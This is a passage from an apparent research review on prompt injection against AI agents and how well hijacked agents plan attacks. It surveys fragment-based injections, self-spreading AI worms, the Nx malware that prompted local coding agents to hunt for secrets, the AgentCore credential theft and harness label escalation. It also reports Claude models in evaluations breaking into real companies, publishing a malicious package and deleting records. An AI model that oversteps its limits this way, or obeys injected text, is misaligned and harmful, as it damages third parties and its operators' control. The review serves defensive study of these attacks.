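Almost every injection tested so far included directions for carrying out the attack, so there is little evidence on how well a hijacked agent plans one when given only an objective. Most of what is known comes from agents that people built or assigned to attack, rather than from hijacked ones.

### An instruction in two pieces

In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would put together an instruction they never saw whole. The researchers split each instruction into two fragments, such as one with the action and one with the recipient, and hid them in thousands of tokens of filler text in an email, a code repository or a Slack message. At the end, they added a cue to find the fragments, combine them and act on the result. The cue could not name the action, the target or the tool.

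An automated search then adapted the attack to each agent, using up to 129 runs per case. One model scored each run from 1 to 10, and another used the scores and comments to rewrite the fragments and the cue.

| Score | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Ignored the cue and did only the user's task |
| 3–4 | Noticed the fragments or the cue but took no relevant action |
| 5–6 | Acted on the injection, but with the wrong tool, details or target |
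| 7–8 | Chose the right tool but got some details wrong |
| 9 | Came very close |
| 10 | Achieved the attacker's goal |

A score of 5 or more roughly corresponds to adopting the goal, and a 10 to completing it. The distribution of scores would therefore give a completion rate for each model. Lee and colleagues used the lower scores only to steer the search, however, and their results by model count only full successes. Each model faced 81 combinations of user task and attacker goal:

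| Model | Whole instruction, no filler | Two fragments, 8,000 tokens of filler | Fragments in separate tool outputs, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47% | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 10% | 72% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54% | 62% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37% | 91% | 44% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 24% | 73% | 52% |
| Average | 33% | 61% | 48% |

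These rates are the share of cases in which the search found a working attack, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because the version in the last column also repeated each fragment three times and added a note encouraging the agent to remember related information.

The study shows that an attacker's instruction doesn't have to appear in one place. It provides little evidence about planning, because the two fragments together contained the whole instruction. Combining them was probably not the hard part either. On the four models that Lee and colleagues tested without filler, the fragments never worked, whereas with 8,000 tokens of filler they worked in 75% of cases. A model that can combine fragments thousands of tokens apart can surely combine adjacent ones, so the filler must have changed whether the agents acted on the instruction,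 not whether they could work it out.

One follow-up test comes closer to planning. Lee and colleagues took attacks that had worked and replaced one fragment with neutral text. The cue alone never worked. The cue with one fragment worked in 0 to 29% of runs, depending on the model and the setting, with the highest rate when Gemma-4-31B was handling email. In the successful runs, the agent did what the attacker wanted after receiving only part of the instruction. But the search could divide the meaning unevenly between fragments, so the remaining fragment may have contained most of it.

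Newer models were not consistently easier or harder to attack. GPT-5.1 was easier to attack with fragments than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.6 Luna resisted nearly every attack. With 8,000 tokens of filler, all seven successes against it were in email. A fixed version of the method, without the search, succeeded in only 5% of cases, so the attacker still needs a copy of the target agent and many trial runs, which a goal-only injection was attractive for avoiding.

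### Whole goals and goals broken into steps

*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of injection on the same goals. The researchers ran 576 attacks on each of four models in the agent OpenClaw, with up to three attempts per attack. One version of the injection stated the attacker's whole objective in a single instruction. Two others broke it into steps, which the researchers wrote by hand for one version and generated with an existing method, StepJack, for the other.

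| Model | Whole objective | Steps written by hand | Steps from StepJack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

Agents given only an objective more likely failed because they refused it than because they couldn't plan the attack. Some of the goals, such as getting the agent to visit a phishing link, take almost no planning, and a few of those should have succeeded if planning had been the obstacle. The tests measured only final success, which is zero in either case, so they don't show that attackers still have to supply the steps. StepJack also picks steps that look harmless, so its version was better disguised as well as more detailed.

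The zeros suggest a drawback of goal-only injections, which is that a bare statement of a harmful objective may be the easiest kind of injection for a model to recognise. A goal that sounds ordinary, like the caterer's request for a guest list, would be harder to recognise.

When the attacker does the planning, agents can finish long attacks. In *ECLIPSE*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked out each sequence of tool calls beforehand in a simulated environment, then rewrote the descriptions of the agent's tools to guide it along the sequence and sent corrections when it strayed. Without defences, up to 96.7% of attacks succeeded, in tests where nearly every task took at least five tool calls. The attacker in this study is the agent's own user, so it is a case of misuse.

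### A worm that finds its own way in

An agent built to attack has no other user's task to return to, so its results depend mostly on its ability. Computer worms are malware that copies itself from machine to machine, and ordinary ones carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks exploit. At the University of Toronto, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to work out an attack on each machine it targets (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). They used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

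The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines running Linux and Windows, including some that stood in for internet-connected devices. It started with no knowledge of the network's layout or the machines' weaknesses. Over 15 runs of seven days each, it correctly identified an average of 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. That is 70% of the network compromised and 62% carrying a copy. (The paper gives the first figure as 73.8%, which is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities, not by the 33 machines.)

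Individual attempts are more useful for judging the model's planning, which was better than its execution. The small model identified the right vulnerability in 82% of attempts but gained administrator access in only 44%. In about two-thirds of the failures to break in, it chose a suitable technique but made a mistake carrying it out, such as a syntax error in the attack code. The worm made up for these mistakes by trying again, often from a copy on another machine.

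Guan and colleagues had done part of the planning themselves. Their harness divided every attack into eight phases, from scanning the network to launching the new copy, and let the model start a phase only after checking that it had finished the previous one. It also made the model abandon approaches that kept failing, and supplied guidance from a library of attack techniques and ready-made tools for copying the worm. The researchers explain that a model with one general instruction and free use of its tools soon loses track of its objective. The model chose how to break into each machine, but it followed a procedure that people had written. Similarly, the shop chatbot chose which harm to do after an attacker had set out the order of its reasoning.

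After failed attempts, the model occasionally went beyond that procedure and rewrote the worm's code to get around a machine's security controls, which nobody had told it to do. It could also use information newer than its training. On three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts after the harness supplied published information about those flaws.

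The network was an easy target because every machine had at least one planted flaw, none ran software to detect intruders, and each could connect to all the others. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. This is fair because Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide.

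### How quickly this ability has grown

The Toronto experiment used one model, so it can't show what a better model would add. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on a similar task. The agent had to find and exploit a flaw in a web application, extract credentials, and start a working copy of an AI agent on the machine it had broken into.

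| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

These are also success rates, so GPT-5's score of zero could be partly due to refusals. If the figures for the two Claude models mainly reflect ability, the completion rate for this kind of attack rose more than thirteenfold from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. Adoption would then have to fall to about 7% of its earlier level for expected damage to stay the same.

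In the full-length RedTeamCUA tests by Liao and colleagues, adoption fell much less between the same two models, from 77% to 50% of the runs in which the agent reached the injection. A model may well be more willing to delete a folder than to break into a server, so the two results can't simply be combined, but they show that models' ability can grow far faster than their resistance to injection.

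### A worm with a script

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied a worm that spreads by hijacking OpenClaw agents that share chat channels. A hijacked agent gets another to copy the attacker's text into the file of standing instructions that OpenClaw loads at the start of each session. The second agent then carries out those instructions and passes the text on.

The text scripts almost every important step. It specifies what the agent should do at the start of a session, such as running a given command or fetching instructions from a given address, and includes instructions for installing the text in the agent's settings and spreading it. The agents improvise only in conversation. If the target hesitates, the infected agent writes follow-up messages with more justification, for up to eight turns, and can start again twice.

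In 2,250 trials on five models, 63% of attacks completed the full cycle of installing, running and spreading. The rate ranged from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on Minimax-M2.5. Repeated attempts raised the success rate, for example from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after the last on DeepSeek-V3.2. But Zhang and colleagues think repetition alone was enough to raise the chance of success, without a cleverer argument. The arguments, which were the only part of the attack the agents devised themselves, may therefore have contributed little.

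The agents' own writing could weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues followed chains of infection for up to five steps. When the agents passed on a link to a fixed package of instructions, the chains averaged 4.8 steps. When they had to reproduce the text in a message, the wording became vaguer with each copy and the chains averaged 3.0 steps. A short statement of a goal might survive rewording better than a script, which depends on exact wording, but the experiment didn't test this.

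AgentWorm and the Toronto worm each provide half of the evidence for hijacked agents that plan attacks themselves. AgentWorm shows agents following an outsider's instructions and spreading them, with hardly any planning. The Toronto worm planned how to break into unfamiliar machines, but it was the attacker's own program, so the attacker didn't need to hijack it.

### Claude models on the open internet

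The Toronto network was a laboratory with planted flaws, but some Claude models have attacked real systems by accident during tests of their hacking skills. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, involving four models and seven runs. In each run, the model was given a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run.

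Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and needed an email address to register. It looked for a way to pay for a phone number so that it could open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, registered and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security vendor's database.

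Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

These runs are good evidence that current models can plan in environments nobody prepared for them. In the Mythos 5 run, the model met an obstacle, tried one way round it and then found another, which is the kind of recovery a long attack needs. The runs can't provide a success rate, because Anthropic found them by searching for models that had got into real systems, first in about 141,000 transcripts and later in about 481 million.

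None of the models was hijacked. The people running the test set the goal, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents, which the company then thought were closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue.

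Whether a model carried on depended on more than its capability. The research model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the transcript. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

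### What carries over to a hijacked agent

The Toronto worm, the agents that Air and colleagues tested, and the Claude models were all assigned the attack. Their results therefore help estimate the completion rate c in the formula for expected damage and, for the Claude incidents, the harm h, but not the adoption rate a. If hijacked agents adopted only 2% of attackers' hacking goals and completed 81% of those, as Opus 4.6 did with assigned goals, 1.6% of attacks would succeed. The tests help to set a limit on what a hijacked agent could do if it fully adopted the goal.

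The same model would probably do worse as a hijacked agent. An office assistant's harness has no library of attack techniques and nothing to steer the model away from a failing approach. The assistant also rarely runs for 10 hours, let alone seven days, without anyone looking at the result. And a hijacked agent still has its user's request in its context, so it can return to that request partway through the attack, as GPT-4o often did in the MUZZLE tests.

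A hijacked agent has an easier job than the Toronto worm in one respect, because it may not have to break into anything. Most of the worm's attempts failed at the break-in, where it had to write working attack code. An assistant that already has its user's mail, files and passwords only has to find a file and share it to send the guest list to the caterer. The small model's 44% success rate at breaking into machines is therefore not an upper limit for attacks that stay within an agent's permissions. It is also not an upper limit for hacking by later models, because they make fewer mistakes in code.

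Multiplying AgentWorm's 63% by another study's completion rate would not give a valid estimate of the missing rate, because the 63% already includes carrying out the script. It also comes from different models, and from agents that received exact instructions for a simple job. The results don't show how many of those agents would have taken up an open-ended goal.

### The missing comparison

Researchers need to inject the same objective, with and without steps, into models of increasing competence. None of the studies described so far does this. RedTeamCUA comes closest, but its injections differed only in whether they spelled out a single command. Rong and colleagues used the same goals in their comparison, but they changed the disguise along with the amount of detail and didn't measure adoption separately.

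A better design would keep the user's task, the tools and the place of the injection the same and vary only the attacker's text. It would use tasks that take perhaps 10 or 20 actions, so that there is something to plan, and several generations of models from one developer in the same harness. Four versions of each attack would be enough:

| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Objective only, injected | How often agents take up a bare goal, and how often they then achieve it |
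| Objective with correct steps, injected | How much the attacker gains by doing the planning |
| Objective with one outdated step, injected | Whether the agent can repair a broken script |
| Objective only, assigned by the user | How well the agent can plan when nobody has to hijack it |

Agents that adopt an injected goal are not a random sample. If agents adopt a goal that comes without instructions only when it looks easy, their completion rate will overstate how well they plan. Giving the agent the objective as an ordinary task avoids this bias, though some models would refuse the more obviously harmful goals even from their users.

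Giving agents the objective directly, rather than injecting it, would also require far fewer trials. To distinguish reliably between completion rates of 40% and 60%, researchers need about 100 adopted goals for each version. With injection, that takes about 200 trials on a model that adopts half of the goals, 2,000 on one that adopts 5%, and tens of thousands on one as resistant as GPT-6 Astra was to OpenAI's automated attacks. Injection tests often yield the least information about planning by the most competent models, whose planning matters most.

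The gap between the first two versions would measure how much the agent's planning helps an attacker. If the gap narrows as models improve, attackers gain less from studying the target, and companies are losing the protection they get from renamed folders and unfamiliar software. If the gap is the same for weaker and stronger models, attackers still have to do their own planning, and a test with scripted injections is a reasonable guide to the danger. Including steps could also raise or lower adoption. Steps may make an injection look more like part of a routine job, or they may give the model more signs that something is wrong, and the results so far are compatible with both.

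## Attacks on agents in use

Intruders have already left part of their planning to AI agents. In the best-documented cases, though, the attacker either had malicious code on the victim's machine or was the agent's own user. These cases give some evidence of how well agents carry out an attacker's goal, but very little of how often outside text can hijack them. Researchers have broken into agent products using methods closer to hijacking, but the researchers planned most of the steps themselves.

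### A destructive prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025 a hacker added a prompt to the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held a GitHub access token with overly broad permissions. The hacker used the token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's next public release, version 1.84.0, automatically included that code.

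404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* quotes the opening of the prompt, which gave the agent the general goal of returning the system to a near-factory state and deleting files and cloud resources. Deleting files takes little planning, but to delete cloud resources, the agent would first have to find out which accounts it could reach from that machine.

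AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems, and nobody learned how far the agent would have got. The hacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater", and that someone with the same access could have done much more damage.

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, called this one of the most bizarre prompt injection cases in recent memory. The altered extension was meant to start the agent and give it the prompt as its task. This differs from an indirect injection, where the agent comes across the prompt while reading something for its user. Even a model that ignored every instruction in documents and web pages could therefore have obeyed this prompt.

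### Malware that asked agents for help

A month later, an attacker stole a token for publishing Nx, a tool developers use to build software projects. The attacker released malicious versions through npm, the public repository for JavaScript packages. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by Wiz, a cloud security company that helped victims respond, describes what happened on the machines of developers who installed those versions.

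Most of the malware was ordinary code. It collected GitHub and npm tokens and other secrets, then posted them in a public repository it created in the victim's GitHub account. It also checked whether the victim had a command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it started the agent with an option that turned off requests for permission, and gave it a prompt asking for a list of files. The agent only had to write the list, because the malware's own code carried out the theft.

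The attacker used three versions of the prompt:

| Version | Role given to the agent | Files to find | Other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | Files whose names suggest cryptocurrency wallets, keys or passwords | Folders to start from, folders to skip, search depth and a long list of name patterns |
| Second | Penetration tester with permission to test the system | "Potentially interesting" text files | Examples of file types |
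| Third | File-search agent | Configuration files, especially those with settings | Examples of file types, and kinds of source code to leave out |

The first prompt was so close to a script that a short conventional program could have done the same search. The second let the agent decide where to look and what was interesting. The third was more specific about the files but still named no starting folder. The attacker was therefore experimenting with how much to leave to the agent. Wiz doesn't break down the stolen secrets by version, so it is unclear which approach found more.

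The second version's cover story involved a penetration tester, someone who attacks a system with its owner's consent. Wiz found that the story backfired because the phrase "penetration testing" led to refusals.

### How little the agents found

Wiz collected data on more than a thousand victims. About half had at least one of the three agents. Roughly 15% had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q, while 15% had two or more agents and 1% had all three. These figures imply that about 46% had Claude, so Claude's behaviour largely determined how the attack went.

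Scaled to 1,000 victims, the figures look like this:

| Stage | Wiz's figure | Per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|
| The malware leaked the victim's secrets | All victims in the sample | 1,000 |
| The victim had an agent installed | About half | About 500 |
| The agent did not refuse | Claude refused almost a quarter of requests, Gemini fewer | At least 375 |
| The agent's list led to stolen files | Under a quarter of cases | Under 250 |
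| Valid secrets in the stolen files | Under 100 in the whole sample | Under 100 |

The third row assumes that every installed agent worked and that none refused more often than Claude, but many did not work. Some victims had no credit left with the provider or had not logged in properly, and Claude sometimes would not start until the user approved the option that skips permissions. Default settings that confine Gemini to one folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches.

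The "under a quarter" figure is probably a share of all victims, including those with no agent, since Wiz counted 250 cases with stolen files in its sample of over a thousand, which is just under a quarter. If so, the agents produced a list that led to stolen files in nearly half of the cases where the victim had an agent.

The lists were poor, however. The agent often searched only the folder that held Nx and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Across the sample, the attacker got more than 20,000 files, with fewer than one valid secret per 200 files. Most of those secrets were for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, although the first prompt targeted wallets.

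The ordinary code exposed far more secrets than the agents did. The first phase of the attack exposed over 2,000 verified secrets, so the agents contributed less than 5% of them. In the second phase, which did not need an agent either, the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts.

The Nx attack is weak evidence about what a hijacked agent can do. It gave agents from August 2025 a single prompt, with no second attempt, and the task was a search with no obstacles to plan around. The rate at which agents refused also doesn't measure resistance to injection, because the malware presented its prompt as the user's own request. An agent could object to what the prompt asked for but had no reason to doubt who had sent it.

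The attack shows what an intruder may gain or lose by using the victim's agent. Wiz says AI makes malware more flexible and may help it avoid detection, but also means more conditions must be met for the malware to work. Those conditions have probably become easier to meet since 2025, as more developers keep a working agent on their machines.

### A novice who breached 14 companies

In 2026 an intruder got much more out of coding agents by directing them personally. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the intruder had broken into a server and was using it to attack others. The server's owner copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine and gave the copy to OALABS. The files showed that the intruder had run most of the attacks through Claude Code, with some use of Codex.

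The intruder gave the agents, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, very little direction. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* gives "recon this" as an example of the instructions, which were full of typos. Claude wrote all the code. The intruder accessed data from at least 14 companies, took over several personal servers and tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, says the agents did all the legwork.

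This is the clearest case of agents filling in the steps of real attacks. A person who types "recon this" names a target and a phase of the attack, and the agent has to decide which services to probe, which tools to use, and what the results mean. The systems belonged to real companies, and nobody had planted flaws in them for the agents to find, as researchers had done on the network the Toronto worm attacked.

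The intruder still had to do some of the planning, such as picking the targets, reading the results and deciding what to ask for next. The logs cover more than 1,000 sessions, or over 70 for each company breached, though many sessions must have involved other targets and other work. An agent that adopts a goal from an email gets no such follow-up instructions. The case also gives no completion rate, which would require the number of companies attacked as well as the number breached.

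Refusals hardly slowed the intruder down. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports nine policy violations flagged by Claude and one by Codex across all the sessions. The intruder got around most of these objections by describing the request differently. The rate is under 1% of sessions, compared with almost a quarter of Claude interactions in the Nx attack, though the two figures measure different things and come from different models. Malware that sends one fixed prompt fails if the agent refuses, whereas an attacker in conversation with the agent can reword the request.

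The intruder was careless even with the agents' help. According to Help Net Security, the intruder asked Claude to edit a résumé with a full name, location and education history, and later confirmed a home IP address to the agent. A competent agent can apparently give technical skill to someone who has almost none without also giving them a professional criminal's judgment.

Other malicious users have run larger operations. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* describes a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several people seeking money and a state espionage operator. Each sustained a campaign against multiple victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic adds that a sophisticated attack no longer reliably indicates a sophisticated attacker.

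All these people were the agents' users, so their requests carried a user's authority. Their cases suggest that agents complete a high proportion of attacks when they accept the goal, but the cases don't show that an outsider could get the same agents to accept it by planting text.

### From one AgentCore agent to all the others

In October 2026 the security company Zenity described a break-in on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service where companies run their agents. An attacker could reach every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region just by talking to one public agent.

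*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the steps. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, which contains a metadata service, an internal address that software can query for temporary credentials. The researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked the agent to fetch the data from that address and send it to their server, and the agent did. A command-line tool worked just as well. Zenity concluded that "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level".

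The credentials also worked outside the platform, so the researchers used them on their own computer and no longer needed the agent. The credentials carried whatever rights AgentCore had given the agent's role, and the default role covered all AgentCore resources in the region.

| Step | Who chose it | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the credentials and send them to an outside server | Researchers | The public agent |
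| List the other agents in the region | Researchers | Researchers |
| Download the other agents' source code | Researchers | Researchers |
| Call internal agents, read private conversations and collect stored keys | Researchers | Researchers |
| Write instructions into other agents' long-term memory | Researchers | Researchers |
| Fetch an outside web page before each answer and follow its instructions | Researchers | The agents with altered memories |

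The public agent thus carried out one task and planned almost nothing. The damage depended on what it could access and hardly at all on its competence. The default role raised the cap on harm in the formula for expected damage from one agent's data to the data of every agent in the region.

The researchers also got in by direct injection, typing their request into the chat. Only the final step resembles a hijack through content the agent reads. Once the researchers had altered an agent's memory, it would load their instructions while working for somebody else. The stolen credentials expire after some hours, but the altered memory stays, and the attacker can change the web page at any time. The agent would still look like the usual company assistant to its users.

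Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already reported the broad role to AWS in November 2025. Unit 42 started from an agent that an attacker had somehow taken over. To read another agent's memory, the attacker needs that memory's identifier, which is hard to guess. Unit 42 found that the role also let the agent download other agents' container images, which hold their code and settings, and that one of these images contained the identifier. By combining two permissions that look separate on a list, the attacker could read private conversations.

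The role also let an agent start code interpreters, which run code under their own permissions. An attacker could look for an interpreter with more permissions than the agent and run code there. Unit 42's researchers found this combination, but a competent hijacked agent might find one like it by itself.

AWS and the researchers disagree about whether this was a flaw. AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation. Cornelißen reports that an AWS spokesperson called what Zenity found "expected and documented behavior". Both sides can be right about the facts, because a documented default still exposes customers who keep it.

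In February 2026, AWS switched AgentCore to a version of the metadata service that makes credentials harder to obtain. Between June 22 and September 29, it narrowed the default role, which no longer lets an agent call other agents, read private conversations or fetch stored secrets. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known use of the attack by criminals.

The February change shows how an agent's competence can weaken a defence. As Spcnet.it explains, the newer metadata service requires the caller to first obtain a session token through a different kind of web request. That stops a tool that can only fetch pages. An agent with a command line can send both requests, and a competent one could learn how from public documentation, without instructions from an attacker.

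The later steps also consist largely of documented commands, which a current agent could probably run itself. An attacker who gave the public agent only a goal would ask it to find out what else it can reach. The success of that attack would depend much more on the model than it did when Zenity gave the agent a single task.

### When the harness promotes hostile text

Models give less authority to tool outputs than to users' messages, but this protects the user only if text is labeled with its correct source. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that harnesses can lose track of where text came from when they build a new prompt.

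These attacks usually work through delegation. A main agent reads a file containing an attacker's instructions and includes them in a task it passes to a subagent. The harness starts a new conversation for the subagent and inserts the task as a user message, so text that entered as tool output now has the authority of a user's request.

He and colleagues rank text at three levels, with tool the lowest, user in the middle and system the highest. An escalation happens when the harness rebuilds the context and assigns a piece of text a higher level than it had when it first entered the agent.

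A test on Codex with GPT-5.5 showed this effect. A repository contained a server program with an obvious backdoor and a file with instructions for the agent to start it. When the main agent read these instructions directly, it inspected the program, recognised the danger and refused. When the instructions were to delegate the job, the main agent did so, and the subagent, which used the same model, started the server.

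Codex also has an automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions and tries to judge whether the user wanted them. In a second test, the delegated message included a statement that the sender knew the risks. The reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk, then allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had not approved anything, but the reviewer had seen the attacker's words labeled as the user's.

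He and colleagues tried 13 harmful objectives on six coding harnesses. They achieved all 13 on every harness when there were no limits on what the agent could run, and all 13 under automatic review on the three harnesses that offered it. Once an attack had raised text to the user's level, it succeeded 97.3% of the time. That figure excludes attempts in which the main agent never passed the text on, so the overall success rate may be lower.

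Other attacks reached the system level. Some harnesses let an agent define a custom subagent with its own standing instructions, and an attacker's text can end up in those instructions. These attacks succeeded in 80.3% of attempts on average.

The researchers again did the planning, choosing the objectives, preparing the repository and working out that delegation would change the label. The main agent decided to go along with the delegation, and the subagent decided how to run the program, which took little thought. The experiment therefore mainly tests adoption, and it shows that whether a model refuses can depend on a label the attacker can change.

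Here the subagent reads the label correctly, but the label is wrong, so better training on ranks would not help and might even make the subagent more obedient. The group-chat attacks on OpenClaw similarly succeeded because that harness presented strangers' messages as the owner's. This differs from the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured inside models, where a model treated text as the user's because of its style, despite the correct label.

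The problem may grow as agents take on longer tasks. He and colleagues reproduced it with scheduled tasks and with persistent goals, which a harness puts back into the context when work resumes. Developers add these features, as they do delegation, so that agents can work longer without help. But they also give hostile text more chances to lose its original label, so a change that raises the completion rate could also raise the adoption rate.

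### Other break-ins by researchers

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack closer to an ordinary indirect injection. The institute attacked Claude Code and Codex while they searched other people's code for security flaws. Text in that code led the agents to run unauthorised code. The attack worked on models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

An agent that reviews code for security is hard to protect because its job is to read code that may be hostile, so the user can't avoid the danger by restricting it to trusted sources. But the researchers built the exploit beforehand, specifically to run code on the reviewer's machine. Such a test shows that an outsider can get in, but it doesn't show how far the agent would then carry the attack by itself.

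News coverage tends to group very different break-ins together. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), for example, describes four research attacks published over about ten days in July 2026 as sharing one flaw. In one, Manifold Security showed that any browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. Claude's extension offers nine built-in tasks and starts one when the user clicks. It did not check that the click was real, so another extension could fake the click with six lines of code.

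That attack needs hostile software in the victim's browser, so it is more like Nx than the caterer's email. The attacker also can't give the agent a new goal, and can only choose from nine tasks that Anthropic's developers wrote. A model that recognised every injection would still run the task, because the request contains no suspicious text. The remedy is to check that the click came from the user.

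### Which attacks get reported

None of these cases is a random sample of attacks on agents, and the ways in which they came to light favour certain kinds.

Researchers tend to publish scripted attacks, and most of the 36 cases in the promptware survey are of this kind. A shortage of goal-only attacks among published cases may therefore reflect how researchers work more than what agents can do.

Logs from real criminals have the opposite problem, because they come from people who made mistakes. Cisco Talos' *keep going bro youve got this* analyses prompt logs that attackers left on computers running tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. One group used AI to write malware, some of it very sophisticated. A careful attacker would delete such logs or keep them on a private machine. The novice who breached 14 companies is known because the owner of a stolen server was alert. A more careful attacker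 who relied on agents just as much might never have appeared in any report.

The Amazon Q hacker wanted publicity, and the Nx malware, unusually, published what it stole on GitHub, where Wiz could collect it and count the files and secrets. Investigators would have known far less about how the agents in the Nx attack had performed if the malware had sent everything to a private server.

AI companies can also detect malicious users more easily than hijacked agents. A malicious user's requests may form a pattern over months. A hijacked agent runs on an innocent customer's account, where most requests are normal and the harmful steps may be a few file searches and messages. Reports from AI companies therefore probably understate hijacking relative to misuse.

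Goal-only hijacks may be especially hard to spot. If a scripted injection hits a hundred companies, the same commands appear in all their logs, and an investigator can search for them. If each company's agent works out its own steps, the logs differ, and the victims may not realise that the same person attacked them. Attackers can also vary the wording of the injected text. Incident records would then include fewer of these attacks than actually happen, though how many fewer is guesswork.

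### Criminal use of injection

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for using indirect injection against AI agents. This is evidence that they intend to attack agents and are preparing to, but it doesn't establish that they have succeeded by giving an agent only a goal.

An investigator would need four things to confirm such a case: text from an outsider in something the agent read, a goal in that text but no steps for reaching it, a record of the agent choosing and taking those steps, and an attacker who was not a researcher. Each of the cases above lacks at least one. Malware started the agents in the Nx attack, the intruder behind the 14 breaches was the agents' user, and the code in Amazon Q never ran. Researchers carried out the attacks on AgentCore and the coding harnesses.

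As of December 2026, these incidents include no confirmed criminal case of a goal-only indirect injection. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because such an attack would be hard to confirm. Investigators would need both the page or email that the agent read and the full log of its tool calls. Many victims may have only one of the two, since an attacker can take down or edit a web page after the agent's visit. Without the original text, a hijacking can look like the agent's own mistake.

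## Designs that keep untrusted text away from planning and tools

Even models that resist most injections follow some of them, so designers also try to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle behind most such designs: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this requirement with current language models, so each of their designs gives up some tasks in exchange for security.

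Some designs keep the attacker's text away from the model that plans. Others let the agent plan freely but block certain combinations of data and tools, or compare each action with what the user asked for.

### Planning before reading

In the plan-then-execute design, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data, and software then blocks any call not on the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John Doe. If a calendar entry tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent can't obey, because the plan has no such call. The entry can still change the text of the email, since the agent reads the calendar before writing it.

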